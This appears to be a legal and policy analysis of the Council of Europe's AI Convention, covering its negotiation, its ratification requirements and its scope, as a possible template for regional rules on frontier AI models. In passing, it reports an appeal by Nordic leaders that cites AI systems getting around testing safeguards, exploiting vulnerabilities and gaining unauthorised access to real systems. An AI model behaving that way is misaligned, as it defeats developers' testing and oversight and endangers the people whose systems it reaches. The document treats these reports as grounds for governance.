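# The Council of Europe's AI Convention as a Template for Regional Rules on Frontier AI Models

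## The Council of Europe, its AI treaty and the question of frontier models

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join commit to keeping the design and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

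The negotiators worried mostly about discrimination, surveillance, censorship and damage to democratic institutions. As of 2026, many governments also worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could do serious harm if misused, or act in ways their developers cannot control. The AI Convention has no rules specifically for such models. But it is binding, states outside Europe can join it, and its preamble leaves room for additions, so it is a natural place to look for a way to commit the states of one region to common safety rules.

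### The organisation in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union and from the similarly named European Council, which is an EU institution. It dates from 1949 and has 46 members. All 27 EU states belong to it, according to its *Member States* page. The other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See have observer status, according to the Council of Europe's *More than just Europe*.

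The most important difference here between the EU and the Council of Europe is their legal power. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, including those whose governments voted against it, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg ensures that states comply. The Council of Europe cannot legislate in this way. It drafts treaties and each government decides whether to join, so a state can belong to the Council for decades and stay out of a treaty that all its neighbours have accepted.

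The Committee of Ministers takes the organisation's decisions. Its members are the foreign ministers of the 46 states or their permanent representatives in Strasbourg, and it decides policy and approves the budget, as the Council of Europe explains. The ministers meet once a year and their deputies every week, according to *The structure of the Council of Europe* by Hungary's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Committee adopted the text of the AI Convention on 17 May 2024, and any amendment needs its approval.

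National parliaments appoint the Parliamentary Assembly's 306 members and as many substitutes, whereas voters elect the EU's European Parliament directly. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, but they can prompt action. According to the Council of Europe, the Assembly called on the Committee of Ministers to draw up a binding instrument on AI and later gave an opinion on the draft. The Assembly was still working on AI in October 2026, when the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page carried news of an Assembly resolution on AI and workers.

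The Secretariat is the Council of Europe's permanent staff, led by a Secretary General whom the Assembly elects for five years. Under the AI Convention, the Secretary General receives each state's ratification and convenes the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of the states that have joined.

The European Court of Human Rights is the Council of Europe's best-known institution. It rules on complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, and its judgments bind the state concerned. The AI Convention gives the Court no role in enforcing it, and Parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The Court could still hear a case about AI, but only if someone alleges a breach of the 1950 convention.

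### The AI Convention and its vocabulary

The AI Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) has 36 articles. They require each state to have measures in place on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy, remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed, and risk management. Those measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. Each state reports on what it has done to the Conference of the Parties. The language is general on purpose. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), stresses that the treaty does not set out to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". The words "frontier" and "model" do not occur in the treaty. Their absence was probably deliberate, since the commentary says the negotiators took into account the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI and drew on the Bletchley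 Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments. The best-known case is the 1992 climate convention, which set a general aim five years before the Kyoto Protocol added binding emission targets. Similarly, according to its preamble, the AI Convention "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues". That clause provides much of the reason to consider the convention as a template for rules on frontier models.

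One such instrument is a protocol, a further treaty attached to an existing one, which binds only the states that ratify it. For example, Protocol No. 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights abolished the death penalty in peacetime, but states that had already accepted the convention each had to decide whether to accept the protocol.

A government that signs a treaty signals its support. When the state ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, it consents to be bound, and it becomes a Party once the treaty takes effect for it. The European Union can join the AI Convention alongside states, so "Party" can also mean the EU. Ratification can come long after signature. The EU signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and ratified it more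 than twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Frontier models and the safety measures people want

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model gives useful outputs. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a series of tasks without separate training for each. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The models behind Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, are examples. A model can leave this category when better ones appear.

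Proposals for governing these models differ a good deal, but five measures keep coming back:

- Testing before release. The developer checks whether a model can, say, help someone break into computer networks or get around the controls on it, and does so before the public can use it.
- Independent evaluation. Someone other than the developer runs or reviews the tests. This is worth little unless the evaluators have enough access to the model to find what the developer missed.
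- Incident reporting. Developers tell the authorities when something has gone seriously wrong, and the authorities tell each other.
- Security of model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and can run it without the developer's safeguards. Experts whose demands appear in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* want protection strong enough to withstand hackers working for a state.
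- Thresholds that trigger action. Governments or companies agree in advance that a certain capability, once a model has it, brings stricter duties or a halt. The experts in the Oxford account want strict requirements to take effect automatically if AI advances rapidly, and to relax if progress slows.

A single country could adopt all five, but the case for common rules is that doing so alone would give it little protection. People can use a model over the internet far from where its developer released it, and thieves can run stolen weights anywhere. A company that dislikes one state's tests may launch its product in a neighbouring state instead. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, argues on similar grounds that national approaches alone cannot regulate AI effectively. He also notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has catalogued more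 than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority of them non-binding.

Hoxtell reports that some of the more than 200 participants in the Council of Europe's 2021 consultation, particularly those from companies and technical communities, feared that rigid or uniform rules would stifle innovation or fail to keep pace with the technology. For frontier models, the concern about pace is harder to answer than the one about innovation, because a common rule becomes outdated in every country at once and all of them must agree to change it.

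### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 heads of government took up a question that had been left to specialists. Early that month Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded in an interview that Digi.no published on 16 September, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was in close touch with colleagues abroad and ready to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly.

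Five days later Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, which appeared as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, though it names no company. It then makes three requests, each to a different audience:

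- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
- "Governments and regional organisations" should develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
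- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Of the five measures, the Call covers testing, evaluation and incident reporting quite fully but does not mention the security of model weights. Its thresholds are milder than those the experts in the Oxford account want, because crossing one would lead to a meeting of states rather than to automatic requirements. Press coverage made the Call sound firmer than it is. The headline of the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described leaders as seeking a UN-backed body, but they had asked only that states "explore" one.

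Twenty-two leaders had joined the Call when it was published, according to the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, and the others came from 20 countries. The Call stayed open for more signatures, and a day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

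Twelve of the original 20 signatories are members of the Council of Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. Four of them are outside the EU, so EU law alone would not give the group common rules. Two more signatories, Australia and Canada, helped negotiate the AI Convention, so more than half of the countries behind the Call have already worked together on an AI treaty in Strasbourg. The other six are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

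The countries missing from the original list matter at least as much as those on it. They include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, as well as France and the United Kingdom, which are both members of the Council of Europe. The British government has since taken the smaller step of agreeing with Norway to deepen their cooperation on AI, including on security and international governance. It did so in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November.

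The Call is a political statement and binds nobody. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded to the leaders' appeals at the UN that week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination but held that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions. The Call's wording supports this point, because it asks companies for mandatory testing, which a company cannot impose on its competitors. Only states can do that, and to ensure the same duty applies in several countries, they need an instrument that binds them to impose it. The Call does not specify which regional organisations it means, but the Council of Europe is an obvious candidate, since it already has an AI treaty and a staff to service it.

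### What a template would have to do

The AI Convention already exists, but it may be unsuitable as a template for regional rules on frontier models. To serve as one, the Convention, or something based on it, has to pass five tests.

A treaty on frontier models must reach the private companies that develop the leading ones. Because treaties bind states, its rules apply to a developer only if it obliges governments to impose them. It also helps if the developer's home state has joined. Hoxtell expects the AI Convention to fall short in obliging governments to regulate developers, because it exempts most private-sector activity from its direct obligations.

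A treaty on frontier models must cover what developers do before release, because much of what people want from them has to happen then. The incidents that alarmed the signatories of the Call included systems getting around the safeguards on their own tests. A treaty that applied only to products on the market would take effect too late to address such incidents.

It must also be precise. Two governments can promise "appropriate" testing, yet one might require months of work by outside specialists while the other accepts a form the company filled in itself. A precise rule specifies which models it covers, which tests they must undergo, who judges the results and what happens if a model fails.

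A government cannot be solely responsible for checking whether its own companies comply, because it may be reluctant to report that a national champion has broken the rules. Checking compliance is also technically hard for frontier models, because the evidence is on a company's servers and few people outside the industry can interpret it.

States must also be able to update the rules. The Council of Europe began work on AI in 2019 and had a treaty text in 2024, and AI changes a great deal in five years. This requirement is in tension with the demand for precision, because a rule exact enough to enforce, such as a list of required tests or a capability threshold, may need revising every year. General principles stay current for longer but leave much undecided.

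## How the treaty was negotiated and how it becomes binding

The Council of Europe finished the text of the AI Convention in May 2024, five years after the political mandate, but the treaty does not yet bind anyone. Getting from signature to binding law will take at least another two and a half years. Governments that want a treaty on frontier models would have to go through the same stages, so it matters which stages took the longest and what the negotiators gave up to reach agreement.

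### From the 2019 mandate to the finished text

According to Hoxtell, the Council of Europe began studying AI's effects on society in the mid-2010s and concluded that some regulation would be useful. The formal process began in May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers met in Helsinki and recognised the need to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, traces the treaty's origins to that decision. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers created the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do this work.

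The ministers argued that the Council of Europe was suited to this work because its member states already had the same human rights obligations, which gave any new treaty a common legal basis, and because some of its earlier treaties had attracted countries outside Europe. CAHAI therefore included the United States, Canada and Japan as observers, alongside the EU, UN bodies, companies, academics and campaign groups, but only the member states could take decisions.

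CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020. It preferred a new binding treaty to a non-binding text or an update of existing treaties, and it weighed a framework convention against an ordinary one, which contains more concrete obligations and can give rights directly to people or companies. As Stoyanova summarises the study, CAHAI saw three advantages in the framework form:

- Detailed legal obligations for AI systems could be premature.
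- States would be more willing to bind themselves.
- Rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

A framework convention was an unusual choice for the Council of Europe. Stoyanova went through the full list of the organisation's treaties and found that few are framework conventions.

For frontier models, the argument that detailed rules would be premature is now the weaker of these reasons. In 2020 it was too early to list required tests for general-purpose models, because hardly anyone had tried to write such a list. Since then the EU has put detailed duties for the most capable models into law, so at least one large legislator no longer thinks it is too early. The political argument about states' willingness is as strong as it was. A state that would accept a duty to manage risk may still refuse a duty to hold back a product that fails a test.

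CAHAI's consultation in spring 2021 found broad support for a binding instrument. Participants disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be, and both disagreements lasted until the end of the negotiations. In December 2021 CAHAI delivered a report on the possible elements of a treaty, and its mandate ended.

The Committee of Ministers then set up the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to negotiate the treaty. All 46 member states had a vote. The five observer states took part without one, as did Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay, according to the Council of Europe. In total, 57 states and the EU took part. The CAI first met in April 2022 and had a first text, the Zero Draft, ready by the end of June.

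Serious bargaining did not begin until the spring of 2023. The EU was still writing its own AI regulation, the AI Act, and the Commission did not want to agree to a treaty that might conflict with it. Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, which caused friction with other delegations. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, so the serious bargaining took place during the first year and a half of public excitement about chatbots, but it started from a plan that CAHAI had drawn up before that excitement began.

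The CAI then released a heavily revised draft in July 2023 and another in December, and it finished in March 2024 after ten plenary sessions in all. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May, and the signing ceremony took place in Vilnius in September.

Only about one of the five years was spent on hard bargaining. More than two were spent exploring whether to have a treaty at all, and much of another was spent waiting for the EU. A later instrument on frontier models could skip some of the exploration, since the states have already agreed that they want binding rules on AI. But it would need its own technical groundwork, and it would probably have to wait again if the EU was revising its own rules on the same models.

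### Fewer details in return for more signatures

Hoxtell describes the main tension in the talks as one between depth (how precise and demanding the treaty is) and breadth (how many states, and which ones, are willing to join). They conflict because every specific duty gives some government a reason to stay out.

The negotiators chose wide participation over a more ambitious text, with less disagreement than one might expect. The United States pressed for a flexible treaty, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed it. But the European Commission and many EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, also preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few countries would join. The EU could accept a loose treaty because its member states would have to follow the AI Act regardless, so the treaty would not weaken any rule that applied inside the EU. Norway and Switzerland are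 outside the EU and did not have this assurance. For them, the treaty might be the main thing holding their neighbours to a common standard.

It is hard to document exactly how the text changed and at whose request, because the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including the positions of different states, are not open to the public. The practice dates back to at least 1965, when the Committee of Ministers rejected a proposal to publish such papers and agreed instead to publish explanatory reports that would not reveal who had argued for what. Stoyanova therefore works from the drafts that the CAI released. Hoxtell interviewed seven people in July and August 2025, among them two members of the CAI's bureau, a Commission representative, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. The drafts are good evidence of what changed, but the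 interviews are a better guide to who wanted the changes. However, the interviewees are anonymous and were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and some of them had an interest in defending the result.

The Zero Draft and a revised version that the CAI published in February 2023 went a good deal further than the final treaty. Both used the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", the last meaning someone whom a system affects. Both applied to the design, development and use of AI by public authorities and private companies. They also gave people specific rights, such as the right to access the relevant records, to have a human review, and to know that they were dealing with an AI system.

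The July 2023 draft dropped the three categories, the direct coverage of companies and nearly all the specific rights. It still said that any person has "the right to know" when they are interacting with an AI system, and that people should have the option of dealing with a human instead where appropriate. The final text dropped that wording too. Article 15 covers notifying people that they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not frame this as a right or mention a human alternative.

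Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. The comparison supports this, and so does the timing, because the cuts appear in the first draft that the CAI published after serious bargaining had begun. However, the CAI stated that its chair and secretariat had prepared the revised Zero Draft and that it did not reflect the outcome of negotiations. Governments had never agreed to those rights, so the drafts show how far they pulled the text back from an opening proposal.

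Stoyanova also argues that a more abstract treaty does not have to be weaker. The obligations in the AI Convention must be consistent with human rights law, so courts and governments can use that law to interpret words such as "transparency" or "accountability". This argument is reasonable for cases such as a welfare agency using an algorithm to stop someone's benefits, because there is a great deal of case law on privacy, discrimination and fair procedure. It is much less helpful for frontier models. Human rights case law contains little about how long an evaluator should test a model for its ability to break into computer networks, or what score should prevent its release. If the negotiators of a frontier treaty leave such details vague, there is no older body of law to supply them.

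### What each side wanted and what it got

Hoxtell's interviewees said the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission mainly wanted the treaty to fit the AI Act, and it succeeded. The treaty includes the idea of stricter measures for greater risks, duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and provisions for testing innovations under supervision. The Commission also wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. It failed to get this, but it secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies.

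The American position depended on what the Biden administration could do without Congress, which had not passed a general law on AI. The administration could set rules for federal agencies and their contractors, so it was willing to accept binding duties on government use of AI and on companies working for public authorities. It refused any duty to regulate the rest of the private sector, and the final text does not require the United States to apply the treaty's detailed principles there.

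The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI. Hoxtell reports its reasoning that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, would then be unable to join without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission could not agree because EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, had just removed it from the AI Act, and gave the Commission no mandate to discuss it. The United States gave way, and the treaty does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

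Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch asked for enforceable rights, independent oversight, outright bans on some uses of AI, and rules that would apply from the earliest stages of research. Governments mostly resisted regulating early research because they feared stifling innovation, and they preferred to focus on when someone uses a system. The groups did win some concessions. Article 16 requires assessments of a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. National security activities are exempt from the treaty, but with the understanding that they must still respect international law. The Explanatory Report also includes language on environmental impact that the groups had requested.

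They had to win these without taking part in the drafting. The CAI let 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry attend its plenary sessions, but only states could join the drafting group, and its documents were classified. Representatives could comment on circulated drafts, usually at short notice, but could not consult their own members about the classified papers. Government officials told Hoxtell that closed drafting made the talks faster and more candid, particularly after a series of leaks. The Commission had at first favoured an open process but gave way when some EU states sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

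Closed drafting would do more damage in a negotiation on frontier models. Governments have long experience of human rights law and can draft it without much help, but companies, universities and independent evaluation groups hold much of the knowledge of how to test a frontier model. A states-only drafting group would need another way to use that knowledge.

Companies put up surprisingly little resistance during the negotiations. Those that took part, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, asked for a narrow definition of AI and consistency with existing frameworks. They saw early on that the treaty would contain general principles for governments to interpret. American firms expected no new regulation from it, and firms in the EU were already concerned with the AI Act. Company attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Talks on mandatory testing or the security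 of model weights are unlikely to be as calm, because such rules would cost the leading developers money and perhaps delay their products.

The negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to keep the United States on board, but the broader participation they hoped to gain has so far been worth little. The United States signed on the first day, though one of Hoxtell's interviewees thought it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed without ratifying. A more demanding treaty might not have attracted these signatures at all, and a later American government could still ratify this one.

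### Article 30 and the missing ratifications

Article 30 of the Council of Europe's treaty requires five signatories to consent to be bound, normally by ratifying, before the treaty can enter into force. At least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. Once both conditions are met, a three-month waiting period begins, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. A state that ratifies later becomes a Party on the same timetable, counted from its own ratification.

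A state must also accept the text largely as written. Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot legislate on everything. States still have a lot of room in how they comply, because the negotiators built so much flexibility into the obligations.

The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe announced. The organisation's website now lists the EU under "Parties", which is slightly misleading because the treaty does not bind the EU or anyone else until the conditions in Article 30 are met.

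The EU's ratification counts toward the five that Article 30 requires from signatories, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty therefore still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

EU countries are not going to ratify the convention separately, although all 27 are Council of Europe members and any three of them would meet the requirement for member ratifications. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) explains that, under EU law, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The AI Convention covers much the same ground as the AI Act, so the Commission argued that "only the Union should become a party". Consistent with this, no EU country appears individually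 on the list of signatories.

One procedure in Brussels thus replaced 27 national ones. The Commission sent its proposal to the governments in June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The governments completed the internal procedure on 21 April with the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2026/1080* (2026). They could decide by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto. Going from proposal to ratification took less than a year, which is quick for 27 countries. More than half of the Council of Europe's members have now in effect made their decision, yet they still don't count towards the three member-state ratifications the treaty needs.

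EU countries might still join individually if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. In that case, the Commission will propose that the member states join alongside the EU. But the Parties will settle the voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, when they have 12 months to agree by consensus on the Conference's rules of procedure. Any such proposal would therefore almost certainly come too late to help with the first five ratifications.

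The EU's demand may also affect whether other states ratify. Suppose the treaty starts with the EU and four states, each of which has one vote. The EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes and could win any ordinary majority vote alone. But the rules need consensus, so each of the first few Parties will be able to block an arrangement it dislikes. Hoxtell expects the early ratifiers to be decisive in shaping how the Conference works, which gives a small country a reason to ratify early.

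The Dutch Treaty Database showed the following position on 23 October 2026:

| Signatories | Signed | Ratified | Can count towards the five | Can count towards the three member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Yes | No |
| Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | September 2024 to June 2026 | None | Yes | Yes |
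| Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | September 2024 to September 2025 | None | Yes | No |

If all four missing ratifications arrived by the end of December 2026, the three-month period would end in March and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. If the last one came in January, the date would move to 1 May. April is the earliest possible date, but meeting it would require four governments to finish within weeks what none of them had managed in the previous two years.

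Some websites nevertheless say that the treaty is already in force. For example, an update dated August 2025 above Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, says that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The Dutch database shows only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway, and France has not signed in its own name. A start on 1 November would also have required the last ratification needed to arrive in July 2025. Yet that September, Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* still described the five ratifications as something to come, and the first, by the EU, came in May 2026.

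### Where the remaining ratifications could come from

Signatures to the treaty cover 42 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. The EU's signature covers 27 of them, and the other 15 signed for themselves. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed, although Türkiye helped to negotiate the treaty and joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

The convention gained ten signatories on the day it opened, seven more over the next 12 months and four after that, according to the change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. Albania, the most recent, signed in June 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Eunews reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's Secretary General, hoped at the opening that ratifications would follow quickly, but there have been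 none outside the EU.

Norway and the United Kingdom both signed on the first day, but more than two years later neither has ratified. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies. The United Kingdom's ratification would matter more than most, because it has a large AI industry outside the reach of EU law.

Switzerland signed in March 2025. It has decided against a general AI law like the EU's and prefers to regulate sector by sector, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a publication of the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, by the law firm Wenger Vieli, describes implementation of the treaty as a central part of the government's plan. The federal authorities have held a working day with interested groups to discuss what implementation involves. The Swiss federal administration's background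 papers for it, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*, cover nine subjects, including impact assessments, "red lines", supervision and research. Switzerland seems to be working out the changes to its own law before it commits itself, which is careful but slow.

The other signatories have less obvious reasons for delay. Albania, Montenegro and Ukraine, among others, want to join the EU, which would require them to adopt the AI Act. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. Ratification should therefore require little more of these countries than they will have to do anyway. They are most likely delaying because the treaty is a low priority, although Hoxtell also notes that governments have become more interested in competitiveness and security since the talks began.

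A delay of this length is not unusual for the Council of Europe. Its Convention on Cybercrime, now one of its most successful treaties, also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. The AI Convention would have taken about as long if it started on 1 April 2027. Computer crime in 2004 was still recognisably what the negotiators had written about in 2001, but a list of tests for frontier models might be out of date before it bound anyone.

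Article 30 counts ratifications without regard to a country's size, so Andorra, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and San Marino could bring the treaty into force together with the EU. That would activate the Conference of the Parties and make it possible to invite countries that took no part in the negotiations to join. It would add very little to the treaty's influence over the companies that build frontier models.

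The governments behind the Call could also bring the AI Convention into force. Iceland, Moldova and Norway joined the Call and signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, and Canada has also signed both. Ratification by these four, added to the EU's, would meet both conditions in Article 30.

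## Which AI activities the treaty covers

If those four states ratified the treaty and brought it into force, its effect on the frontier AI industry would depend on Article 3, which sets the scope. The article covers all of governments' own AI activities and lets each Party choose how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security, national defence and most research. In a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) described scope as the most disputed issue in the negotiation.

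Article 3 of the Council of Europe's treaty applies to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement. The treaty's Explanatory Report gives model building, fine-tuning and testing as examples of lifecycle activities. Training a frontier model is therefore one of the activities the treaty is meant to cover.

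The condition about interference matters more, because a government that wants to use the treaty against a frontier risk has to describe the risk as a threat to rights or institutions. This is easy for a model that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, since patients' lives would be at stake. It is harder for a model that evades its developer's controls inside a laboratory but has not yet affected anyone outside.

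### Public authorities and those acting for them

Each Party must apply the whole treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. According to the Explanatory Report, public authorities include private persons who exercise official powers and public bodies at every level, from municipalities to supranational organisations. The same rules apply to a company when a public body delegates a task to it, directs its work or hires it.

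Stoyanova shows that this follows general international law on when a state is responsible for what others do. She adds that the meaning of "acting on behalf" of an authority could be contentious, and frontier models show why. Suppose a tax office buys access to a company's frontier model. The treaty covers the office's purchase and use of the model, and most likely the company's work running the service for it. But the company probably did not act on the tax office's behalf when it trained the model a year earlier for customers worldwide. Governments can still demand safety evidence as a condition of buying, which gives them some influence over developers that want public contracts.

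### Private companies and the three declarations

For all other private activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies the treaty, it must file a declaration specifying whether it will apply the treaty's detailed duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those duties are in Chapters II to VI and include transparency, remedies and risk management.

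By September 2026 three of the 21 signatories had filed a declaration on private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database has the full wording.

| Signatory | Date | Choice for private companies | Details given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | No limits or exceptions |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures | Names no measures |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI | Covers companies placing AI systems on the EU market, making them available or using them in the EU; works through the AI Act |

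Norway's declaration is the broadest. The EU made the same choice, but with conditions. Its declaration lists only marketing, supply and use within the EU, not development. Under the declaration, the EU carries out its duties through the AI Act, and other EU law "may also apply". The EU evidently thinks it has already done most of what the treaty requires of it in the private sector.

Ukraine's declaration largely repeats Article 3, so Ukrainian companies could not learn from it what the government expects of them. This approach may be temporary, since joining the EU would bring Ukraine under the AI Act.

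The other 18 signatories have until ratification to decide. They include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, so it is still unknown how far the treaty will apply to most of the large AI companies outside the EU. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of lawyers, urged the other early signatories to follow Norway.

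### What "other appropriate measures" commits a state to

A state that chooses other appropriate measures must act, but the treaty does not specify how. The Explanatory Report says that addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging those risks" and requires legislative, administrative or other measures. However, the same paragraph says that a state need not pass new laws and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". Elsewhere, the report mentions official guidance, circulars and industry agreements as possible ways to carry out the treaty.

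Babická and Giacomin object that neither the treaty nor the commentary explains what the measures can be. This is a little too strong, given those examples, but they are right that there is no minimum. Some obligations do remain:

- The state must match its measures to how severe and how likely the harm is, because Article 3 refers back to the treaty's object and purpose.
- It must report on what it has done about private companies within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that.
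- It may not use its choice to limit its existing obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A government that joins the treaty does not have to apply its detailed duties to companies, including the one on testing AI systems before their first use. It could therefore collect the safety policies that frontier developers have published, issue some guidance and report this as its way of addressing AI risks. If a developer later abandoned its policy, the other Parties could argue that the government was no longer doing enough, but they could not point to a specific rule that the government had broken.

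Switzerland is an example of how a government might combine binding and voluntary measures. The Swiss federal government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting on implementing the treaty through voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. The government is also drafting a law with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Public consultation on the law is scheduled for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the federal communications office (OFCOM). The government also considered a minimal implementation with stronger obligations for the state than for private actors, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. Switzerland has not yet filed a declaration, and a plan of this kind could fit under either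 choice.

Stoyanova goes further and finds the two choices hard to distinguish. The detailed duties mostly require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the commentary, these can also be administrative measures. Norway's declaration is therefore less demanding than it sounds. The main difference is that Norway must have measures for companies on every subject in Chapters II to VI, while Ukraine can decide which subjects need attention. This still matters for frontier models, because risk management and testing are among the subjects Norway must cover.

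### The exemptions for security, defence and research

The national security exemption is optional. A Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security, but a government could choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption covers companies as well as public agencies. Exempt activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions.

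The Explanatory Report sets two limits on the national security exemption. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers dual-use systems, which have both security and civilian uses, but only for their civilian purposes. Article 3 does not define national security, so each government will make the first judgement about what the term includes.

The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The negotiators took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. This gap is harder to close than the others because the same Statute would apply to a later Council of Europe treaty on frontier models. Babická and Giacomin object that the organisation's human rights law does apply to military activity, and that the European Convention on Human Rights lets states depart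 from some rights in wartime. They also warn that military technology often finds civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly.

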